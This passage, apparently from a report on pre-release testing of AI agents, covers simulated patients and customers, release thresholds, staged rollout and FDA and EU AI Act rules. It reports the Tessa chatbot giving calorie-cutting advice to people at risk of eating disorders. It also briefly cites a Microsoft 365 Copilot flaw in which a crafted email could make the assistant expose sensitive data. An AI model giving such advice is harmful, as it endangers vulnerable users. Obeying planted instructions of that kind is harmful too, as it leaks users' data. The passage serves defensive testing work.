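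The experiment also shows that testing models alone can mislead a clinic choosing between them. Alone, Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases and Command R+ in 90.8%, which suggests that switching to Llama 3 would gain about eight points. In conversation with people, Llama 3 mentioned one in 67.0% of cases and Command R+ in 73.2%. The reversal could be due to chance, but an eight-point gain is very unlikely, because treating the published margins as independent gives a range from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. Counting what the model mentioned in conversation wouldn't have identified the best choice either, because people who used Command R+ named the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers.

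These participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might try harder or panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The researchers registered the human experiment in advance but added the tests of models alone afterwards. None of this makes the simulated patients a good substitute for people, because they gave different results with the same scenarios and models. Bean and colleagues conclude that developers should test medical chatbots with real users before releasing them to the public.

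### When the record gives away the diagnosis

Simulated patients are usually based on hospital records, which doctors finish after they know what was wrong. A discharge summary includes the symptoms that turned out to matter and leaves out others, so an agent that reads a case based on one gets clues to the diagnosis that no doctor had when the patient arrived.

Zhu and colleagues measured this effect using 27,489 emergency admissions from one US hospital database. They suspected that a simulator given the diagnosis might generate test results that point to it, and that the description of the patient might also reveal it. Benchmark builders had mostly guarded against obvious leakage by telling simulators not to reveal the diagnosis and filtering out descriptions that name it.

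The researchers wrote down a decision rule for each test before running it. The first six tests all failed to meet their rules:

- Four tests looked for leakage into simulated blood-test results and found none. Telling the simulator the diagnosis made it at most 1.4 percentage points easier to identify from the results. Simulated results also pointed to the diagnosis less clearly than real ones.
- One test asked whether an agent scored higher when its simulator knew more. It was inconclusive, because the agent hardly used the results. It was right in 20.7% of cases with real blood tests, 19.3% with simulated ones and 19.6% with none.
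- One test compared patient summaries with the main complaint on arrival. It failed because the researchers had chosen a poor measure, which compared raw probabilities from two differently calibrated programs. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 35.7% to 49.1%, but they still reported the test as unsupported, as their rules required.

The most important finding came from exploratory work after these failures, in which four language models read different descriptions of the same patients and picked one of 50 diagnosis groups. The researchers then registered a seventh test that repeated the comparison on other patients from the same database, and it met its rule for success.

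| What the models read | First set of patients | Registered repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Information recorded at or before arrival | 25.4% | 25.0% |
| Summary in the style of a benchmark | 39.7% | 36.2% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 43.1% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses left the gap unchanged, but a list of names misses words such as "melena", the black stools that suggest bleeding in the gut. A doctor in the emergency department could have asked about the patient's stools, so some of this information isn't hindsight. The database has no notes that emergency doctors wrote when patients arrived, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

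In another exploratory result, six agents that could order examinations all scored higher with the benchmark summaries, by 7.2 points on average, but their ranking barely changed. The published rank correlation of 0.87 means that 14 of the 15 pairs kept their order. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer comparing two agents, but these agents ran on models of very different sizes, and nobody tested whether the order also holds for two similar versions.

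Simulated blood-test results could distort such a comparison more easily. General models acting as gatekeepers kept only 16–32% of the diagnostic information in real results, or 43–62% by a more sensitive measure. DiagGym's specially trained model kept about three-quarters. A candidate that orders more blood tests than the incumbent may therefore look less useful in simulation than it would be on a ward.

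The bias can also favour the candidate. In an exploratory analysis of 175 cases that doctors usually diagnose from blood tests, a stronger agent had the correct diagnosis among its top five 9.1 percentage points more often when the gatekeeper had the patient's history and diagnosis than when it had only the main complaint. One likely reason is that the gatekeeper made patients too typical. For example, some patients with an infection have a normal white-cell count, but a gatekeeper given that diagnosis may return a high count, which makes the case easier to diagnose. Zhu and colleagues used only models they could run themselves, so the size of these effects may differ with the strongest current models.

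### The Tessa chatbot

In 2023, a chatbot offered by the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) turned out to be giving harmful advice after an earlier change by its supplier, Cass, which ran the software. The chatbot, Tessa, was meant to prevent eating disorders. Researchers had written its replies in advance, and it had helped reduce concerns about weight and body shape in a randomised trial of 700 women at risk.

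In spring 2023 NEDA announced it was closing its telephone helpline, which drew public attention to Tessa. At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot and published its replies. It had advised her to count calories, weigh herself every week and eat less than her body needed to lose weight. A psychologist got similar advice. NEDA took Tessa offline within about a day.

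Cass said it had upgraded the software the year before, adding a question-answering feature that used generative AI. NEDA said nobody had consulted it about the change. The trial had tested fixed replies, so its results could no longer show that Tessa was safe once the software could write new ones. NEDA also said that more than 2,500 people had used the chatbot without it learning of any such replies, but that is little reassurance unless somebody was reading the conversations.

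A few simulated conversations would very probably have produced the bad advice, since two people got it soon after they started looking. But NEDA would have needed to know that there was a new version to test, and it would have needed the right grader. Counting calories and eating a little less is ordinary advice for someone who wants to lose weight, so a grader checking for accurate health information might have passed every reply. The advice was dangerous for people with eating disorders, so the grading had to account for the possibility that the user had one.

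An organisation that buys an agent can protect itself with a contract that requires the supplier to announce every change. It can also run the same set of simulated conversations every night to catch unannounced changes.

### What the FDA requires before a change

Makers of AI medical devices in the US have a formal way to plan changes. Normally, a maker must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in 2022, the FDA can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

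1. *The changes.* The maker lists specific changes that it intends to make and can test. It also says whether they will happen automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. *The method.* For each change, the maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass mark in advance.
3. *The consequences.* The maker compares the changed device with the original, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes might affect one another.

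Suppose a hospital device flags patients who may need emergency care, and its plan allows retraining every three months if the new version still catches at least 97% of emergencies. If a new version catches 96%, the maker can't release it under the plan, even if it raises far fewer false alarms. Nubank also sets its criterion before running a simulation, but here a regulator has seen the criterion.

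A plan also can't give the device a new intended use, and it covers only changes the maker can describe in advance. A move to the supplier's next language model would be hard to include, because nobody yet knows how that model will behave.

The FDA lets the maker propose the tests, but expects the test data to represent the device's intended patients and to be separate from the training data. A maker could include simulated conversations in its evidence, but the FDA's main guidance on simulation, from November 2023, offers little help. It covers models based on physical or biological principles and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so it applies to models like the diabetes simulator but not to a language model playing a patient.

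Its reasoning still applies well to agents. A maker must specify which question the simulation will help to answer. The maker then needs stronger evidence that the simulation is accurate if the decision depends heavily on the simulation, or if a wrong answer could seriously harm someone. Tests with simulated patients might be enough to reject a candidate agent that ignores chest pain, but given the Oxford results, they would be weak evidence that the public can use a chatbot safely.

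Many healthcare agents fall outside the medical device rules. US law excludes software that only handles administrative work, such as booking and billing, and software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis for its recommendations themselves. That exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients. But the FDA judges a product largely by what its maker intends it for, so a general chatbot that nobody markets for diagnosis or treatment is usually not a medical device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

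A clinic's booking agent may handle only administrative tasks and still encounter an emergency. For example, a patient might ask to move Thursday's appointment to next week and add that her chest has felt tight since this morning. Like the bank's card agent, the booking agent has to notice a sign of danger in a routine request. If the clinic changes the agent's instructions to make bookings faster, it should simulate patients who mention such symptoms in passing, including some who play them down, and check how many the agent books in for next week without addressing the symptoms.

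## What should a simulated result decide?

Suppose the clinic runs those simulations, and the changed booking agent handles every simulated emergency correctly. The clinic can then release the change, keep the old version or test further. Its choice should depend on how much it trusts the simulation, what it would gain from a good release and what it would lose from a bad one.

### A threshold for release

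Call the benefit of releasing a good candidate *B* and the loss from releasing a harmful one *H*, both compared with keeping the incumbent. If *p* is the chance that the candidate is harmful, a release gains (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H* on average. This is positive when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the loss would equal the benefit, the firm should release anything with less than a 50% chance of harm. If the loss would be nine times the benefit, the chance of harm must be below 10%.

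A simulation helps by changing *p*, the probability that a candidate is harmful. Suppose one in ten of a firm's candidates is harmful, and the simulation catches 80% of the harmful ones but also fails 20% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are harmful, and 20 of those pass. The other 900 are good, and 720 of those pass. So 20 of the 740 candidates that pass are harmful, or 2.7%. Of the 260 that fail, 80 are harmful, or 31%.

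| Loss from a harmful release | Without simulation | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.25 × *B* | Release | Release | Release |
| 2.25 to 9 × *B* | Release | Release | Hold |
| 9 to 36 × *B* | Hold | Release | Hold |
| More than 36 × *B* | Hold | Hold | Hold |

The same counts give the limits, which are 36 good candidates for every harmful one among those that pass (720/20) and 2.25 among those that fail (180/80). The simulation can change the decision only between these limits.

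Suppose the bank's candidate would save €200,000 a year in staff time if it works but cost €2 million if it leaves stolen cards active. *H* is then ten times *B*, and the threshold is 9.1%. The bank should hold an untested candidate, which has a 10% chance of being harmful, but release one that has passed. At the clinic, a missed emergency might make *H* a hundred times *B*, which lowers the threshold to about 1%. A version that passes still has a 2.7% chance of being harmful, so the clinic shouldn't give it to all its patients based on the simulation.

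A simulated result can't justify a full release, but it can help the clinic decide whether to try the candidate on any patients at all. If the clinic tries the candidate on 1% of patients and the harm shrinks in proportion, a harmful candidate does *B* of harm instead of 100 × *B*. The expected harm from that trial is 0.1 × *B* for an untested candidate and 0.027 × *B* for one that has passed the simulation, so simulating first removes nearly three-quarters of the expected harm. Simulation is therefore necessary as a first screen when the stakes are highest. Some harms also don't shrink with the size of the trial, because an agent could publish the whole patient database while handling its first patient.

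A second test could bring the 2.7% down further. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, there would be 144 good candidates for every harmful one among those that passed both, which is enough for the clinic. A second batch of conversations from the same simulator wouldn't provide that independence, because it would have the same blind spots. If the simulated patients always describe chest pain clearly, a candidate that misses vague descriptions will pass both times.

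The formula treats harm as all or nothing, but real candidates cause many kinds of harm to different degrees. It also leaves out who gains and who loses. The bank saves staff time, while a customer may lose money or spend weeks trying to get it back. A bank that counts only its own losses will set *H* too low and release candidates too readily.

### Finding the two error rates

The 80% and 20% figures are invented, and firms seldom know the real ones. A firm that releases only candidates that pass will eventually learn about some harmful candidates its simulator missed, but almost nothing about the good ones it rejected.

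The bank can estimate how many harmful candidates it catches by deliberately damaging its own agent. It might delete the rule that sends unfamiliar payments to staff, or give the agent last year's fees. It then simulates each damaged version as if it were a real candidate, ideally without telling the people who run the test that it is damaged. Versions that the bank released and had to withdraw are even better because their faults weren't invented for the test, as long as the bank hasn't since adjusted the simulator to catch those faults.

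To measure false alarms, the bank can test the current agent against a copy of itself. Any failure of the copy is a false alarm. This measures only the false alarms that come from chance. A simulator may be biased against a good agent that behaves differently from the current one, so the bank should also test old versions that did well with real customers.

These estimates will be rough. If the simulation catches 16 of 20 damaged versions, the 95% interval for its true catch rate runs from 56% to 94%. With the other figures unchanged, the largest loss at which a pass justifies a release could be anywhere from about 16 to 126 times *B*. A firm whose *H* is 50 times *B* couldn't tell whether a pass justified a release. The estimated catch rate is also probably too high, because people tend to plant the kinds of faults they already test for.

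The bank also needs to estimate the chance that a change will cause harm before simulating it. If it had to withdraw three of its last 30 releases, 10% is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary change, but the estimate should be higher for a new model than for a corrected fee. If the initial estimate is 30%, a candidate that passes the simulation still has a 9.7% chance of causing harm, about the same as an ordinary candidate that nobody has tested.

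### The best of twenty candidates

A cheap simulator encourages developers to try many candidates and keep the best. Suppose the bank tries 20 wordings of its new sentence, and every one of them fails in 20% of conversations, exactly like the incumbent. It runs each on 250 simulated conversations. The measured failure rate of a single candidate then has a standard deviation of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 250) ≈ 2.5 points

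The lowest of 20 such results is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the true rate. The winner will therefore appear to fail about 15% of the time, and the developers will think they have cut failures by nearly a quarter when they have changed nothing. This happens even if the simulator is a perfect copy of reality, because the bank has selected the candidate whose conversations happened to go best.

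If the bank knows the incumbent's failure rate accurately and accepts a 5% risk of a false improvement for each candidate, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one of the 20 will look significantly better.

Developers can also overfit without selecting from a large batch, by reading the failed conversations, editing the instructions and rerunning the same scenarios. If three of those scenarios involve an unfamiliar payment to a shoe shop, a developer may add a rule about unfamiliar shops. The candidate then passes all three, but it may still reassure a customer who doesn't recognise a monthly subscription.

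The remedy is for someone outside the team to set aside, before development starts, a group of scenarios that the developers never see. Once the developers have chosen a candidate, it runs on these scenarios once, alongside the incumbent. In the example above, the winner's failure rate will on average return to 20%. With 250 fresh conversations, the margin of error is still about five points either way, so detecting a modest improvement requires a larger set.

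If the candidate does badly and the developers study the failures, those scenarios are no longer a fair test of the next candidate, and the developers need new ones. A simulator can produce these with little effort, but they have to be different situations, not the same lost card with a different name and amount. New scenarios also don't correct the simulator's biases.

### A sequence for a release

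For a change that could seriously harm someone, the tests should start with those that expose nobody. The bank's sequence might look like this:

1. *Fix the criterion.* The bank writes down the improvement it wants and the failures it won't accept. Needless transfers must fall by at least five points, for example, and none of 300 simulated customers with an unfamiliar payment may be left with a stolen card that still works. A clean record in those 300 runs would rule out a failure rate above about 1% in that situation. Nubank also fixes its criterion first. The bank records its forecast of the live results at the same time.

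2. *Simulate ordinary use.* The bank runs the incumbent and the candidate on the withheld scenarios. A criterion can't reveal how the agent behaves, and reading the new instructions reveals little more. Simulated conversations show what the agent does at the fourth or fifth turn, and how often common failures occur.

3. *Try to cause rare harms.* Ordinary simulated customers don't pretend to be someone's husband to get his wife's new address, so the bank needs testers who do. They should also attack the agent through the material it reads. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety, describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. No realistic sample of office conversations would be likely to include that email. The survey also emphasises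 checking an agent's steps as well as its results, since an agent may break a rule along the way and still reach the right ending.

4. *Run a shadow test.* The candidate drafts answers to live messages, with any tool that could alter a record disconnected. Simulated customers and attackers behave as somebody imagined they would, whereas live messages contain the real mixture of requests, spelling and missing details. If the shadow test runs on the servers that the bank will use after release, it can also reveal installation faults such as a server that still has old code.

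5. *Release in stages.* Until this step no customer has replied to anything the candidate wrote. A 1% release shows whether real people believe its explanations, lose patience or leave. The bank should decide beforehand which results will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. Someone should also read a random sample of conversations, including those with satisfied customers.

6. *Compare the forecast with the outcome.* A staged release may show that the agent works well without showing whether the simulation had predicted it. The bank therefore compares the failure rates it forecast in the first step with the real ones, as OpenAI did after its releases. The comparison comes too late to protect the first customers, but it shows how much to trust the simulator next time. After enough releases, it also improves the estimates of the two error rates.

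If the main uncertainty is about the bank's own systems, a shadow test might come before the adversarial tests, since it is the quickest way to find out whether the tools work at all. The staged release should still come after the other tests, because it is the first step in which a mistake reaches a customer.

### Is the sequence worth the cost?

Six steps for one added sentence looks excessive, and a small firm may not have the staff.

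The earlier figures give a rough idea of what simulation is worth. Without it, the bank should hold its candidate and gain nothing. With it, the bank has a 72% chance of releasing a good candidate worth €200,000 and a 2% chance of releasing a harmful one that costs €2 million. That comes to

0.72 × €200,000 − 0.02 × €2,000,000 = €104,000

for each candidate, before the cost of testing. If the simulator costs €300,000 to build, three candidates would roughly repay it. A week's delay to a good candidate costs the bank about €3,800. The expensive parts are building the simulator and maintaining it, and the bank can spread those costs over every later change.

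This answer depends on the simulator being reasonably accurate. If it catches only half of harmful candidates, its value to the bank falls to €44,000. If it catches only 20% of them while still failing 20% of good ones, a pass provides no information about whether a candidate is harmful.

The objection is right about many changes. When the loss is less than 2.25 times the benefit, neither result of the example simulation would alter the decision, so the bank can skip it and start with a small release. Rewording a greeting or correcting a published fee will usually fall into this group. An urgent repair may also justify less testing before release. If the incumbent is leaking account details, delaying the candidate lets the leaks continue, and *B* includes all the leaks that a quick release would stop. Disconnecting the faulty tool while the tests run may be even better.

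### The role OpenAI gives simulation

OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a "complementary signal" in its pre-release safety review, alongside targeted evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke failures) and other checks. Simulation has a stronger role at Nubank and Meituan, where candidates must meet a criterion that includes simulated results before they reach a live comparison.

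The weaker role makes sense for OpenAI's purposes. Williams and colleagues introduced replay because most tests before release give limited evidence of how often a failure will occur in use, and the method is well suited to providing that evidence for fairly common failures. But its least accurate forecast was far too low, and it can't detect very rare failures, which may include the harms that would justify stopping the release of a very capable model. Releasing such a model would therefore require evidence beyond a good replay result, though a bad result could be a good reason to hold it back.

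### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes testing before release a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, although the duty doesn't apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes in full, postponed it and set two dates:

- *2 December 2027* for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include assessing creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.
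- *2 August 2028* for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The bank's card-delivery agent would probably be in neither group, but an agent that judged whether a customer could afford a loan would be in the first.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the EU AI Act's rule on managing risk, requires firms to test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose before they sell it or put it into use. A limit set before the test, such as "at most 1% of these conversations may end in a missed emergency", appears to qualify. The rule also covers misuse that a firm could reasonably foresee, and requires firms to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. It doesn't mention simulation, so firms may presumably use simulated results if they are good enough evidence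 of how the system will perform.

The article also requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but gives no number. This differs slightly from the release threshold because a firm must first remove or reduce risks through the system's design as far as technically feasible. A large benefit therefore doesn't by itself excuse a harm the firm could have prevented. The risk assessment also continues after release, using data from real use. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

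A firm that later changes a high-risk system may have to show again that it meets the Act's requirements. This applies if the change is a "substantial modification", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

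It is much less clear whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) considers a supplier that replaces the model inside a tool for ranking job applicants, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated it. Schnurr also lists revised instructions, added tools and altered safeguards among the changes that could affect a system's risks. The paper was written for the think tank CERRE, in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft support. The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026.

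A firm therefore has an incentive to describe its future changes broadly in the first assessment, so that fewer count as unforeseen. The FDA's change plans have a similar purpose but must list specific changes and a test for each. If the EU's guidelines accepted a vague promise to "update the model from time to time", the duty to reassess would have very little effect. A plan that named the kind of change, the simulations to be run and the pass mark would be much more convincing.

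Even when a new assessment is necessary, a firm doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves unaffected, according to the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites. With a language model, though, a firm can't easily know which aspects those are. One way to find out is to run the old and new versions on the same simulated conversations.

If a bank buys a high-risk lending agent and substantially modifies it, the bank takes on the provider's duties for the modified system. Under the amended Act, the original supplier must then share its technical documentation, tell the bank how the system is known to fail, and give the bank access for testing. This would help the bank build a simulator, since suppliers might otherwise refuse access.

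High-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This spares firms from reassessing all their existing systems at once, but it also gives them a reason to keep using an old agent when a better version exists.

The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Firms may test high-risk systems with real people before release if they follow separate rules, which include a testing plan. Schnurr finds it unclear how A/B tests inside a product already on sale fit this scheme. Simulations largely avoid this question because no customer interacts with the candidate. Data protection law still applies if the bank replays its customers' conversations or builds simulated customers from them.

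The hardest case for the Act may be a change that looks harmless in the system being changed. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. The first rates each patient's surgical risk. Another monitors patients on the ward after surgery and adjusts how readily it raises an alarm based on that rating. The first supplier then makes an update that its system's original assessment allowed for, and the ratings become more accurate for elderly patients. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Testing the updated system alone would show only the improvement. Finding the problem would require running simulated patients through the whole chain. Schnurr regards the division of responsibility among the suppliers as an open question.
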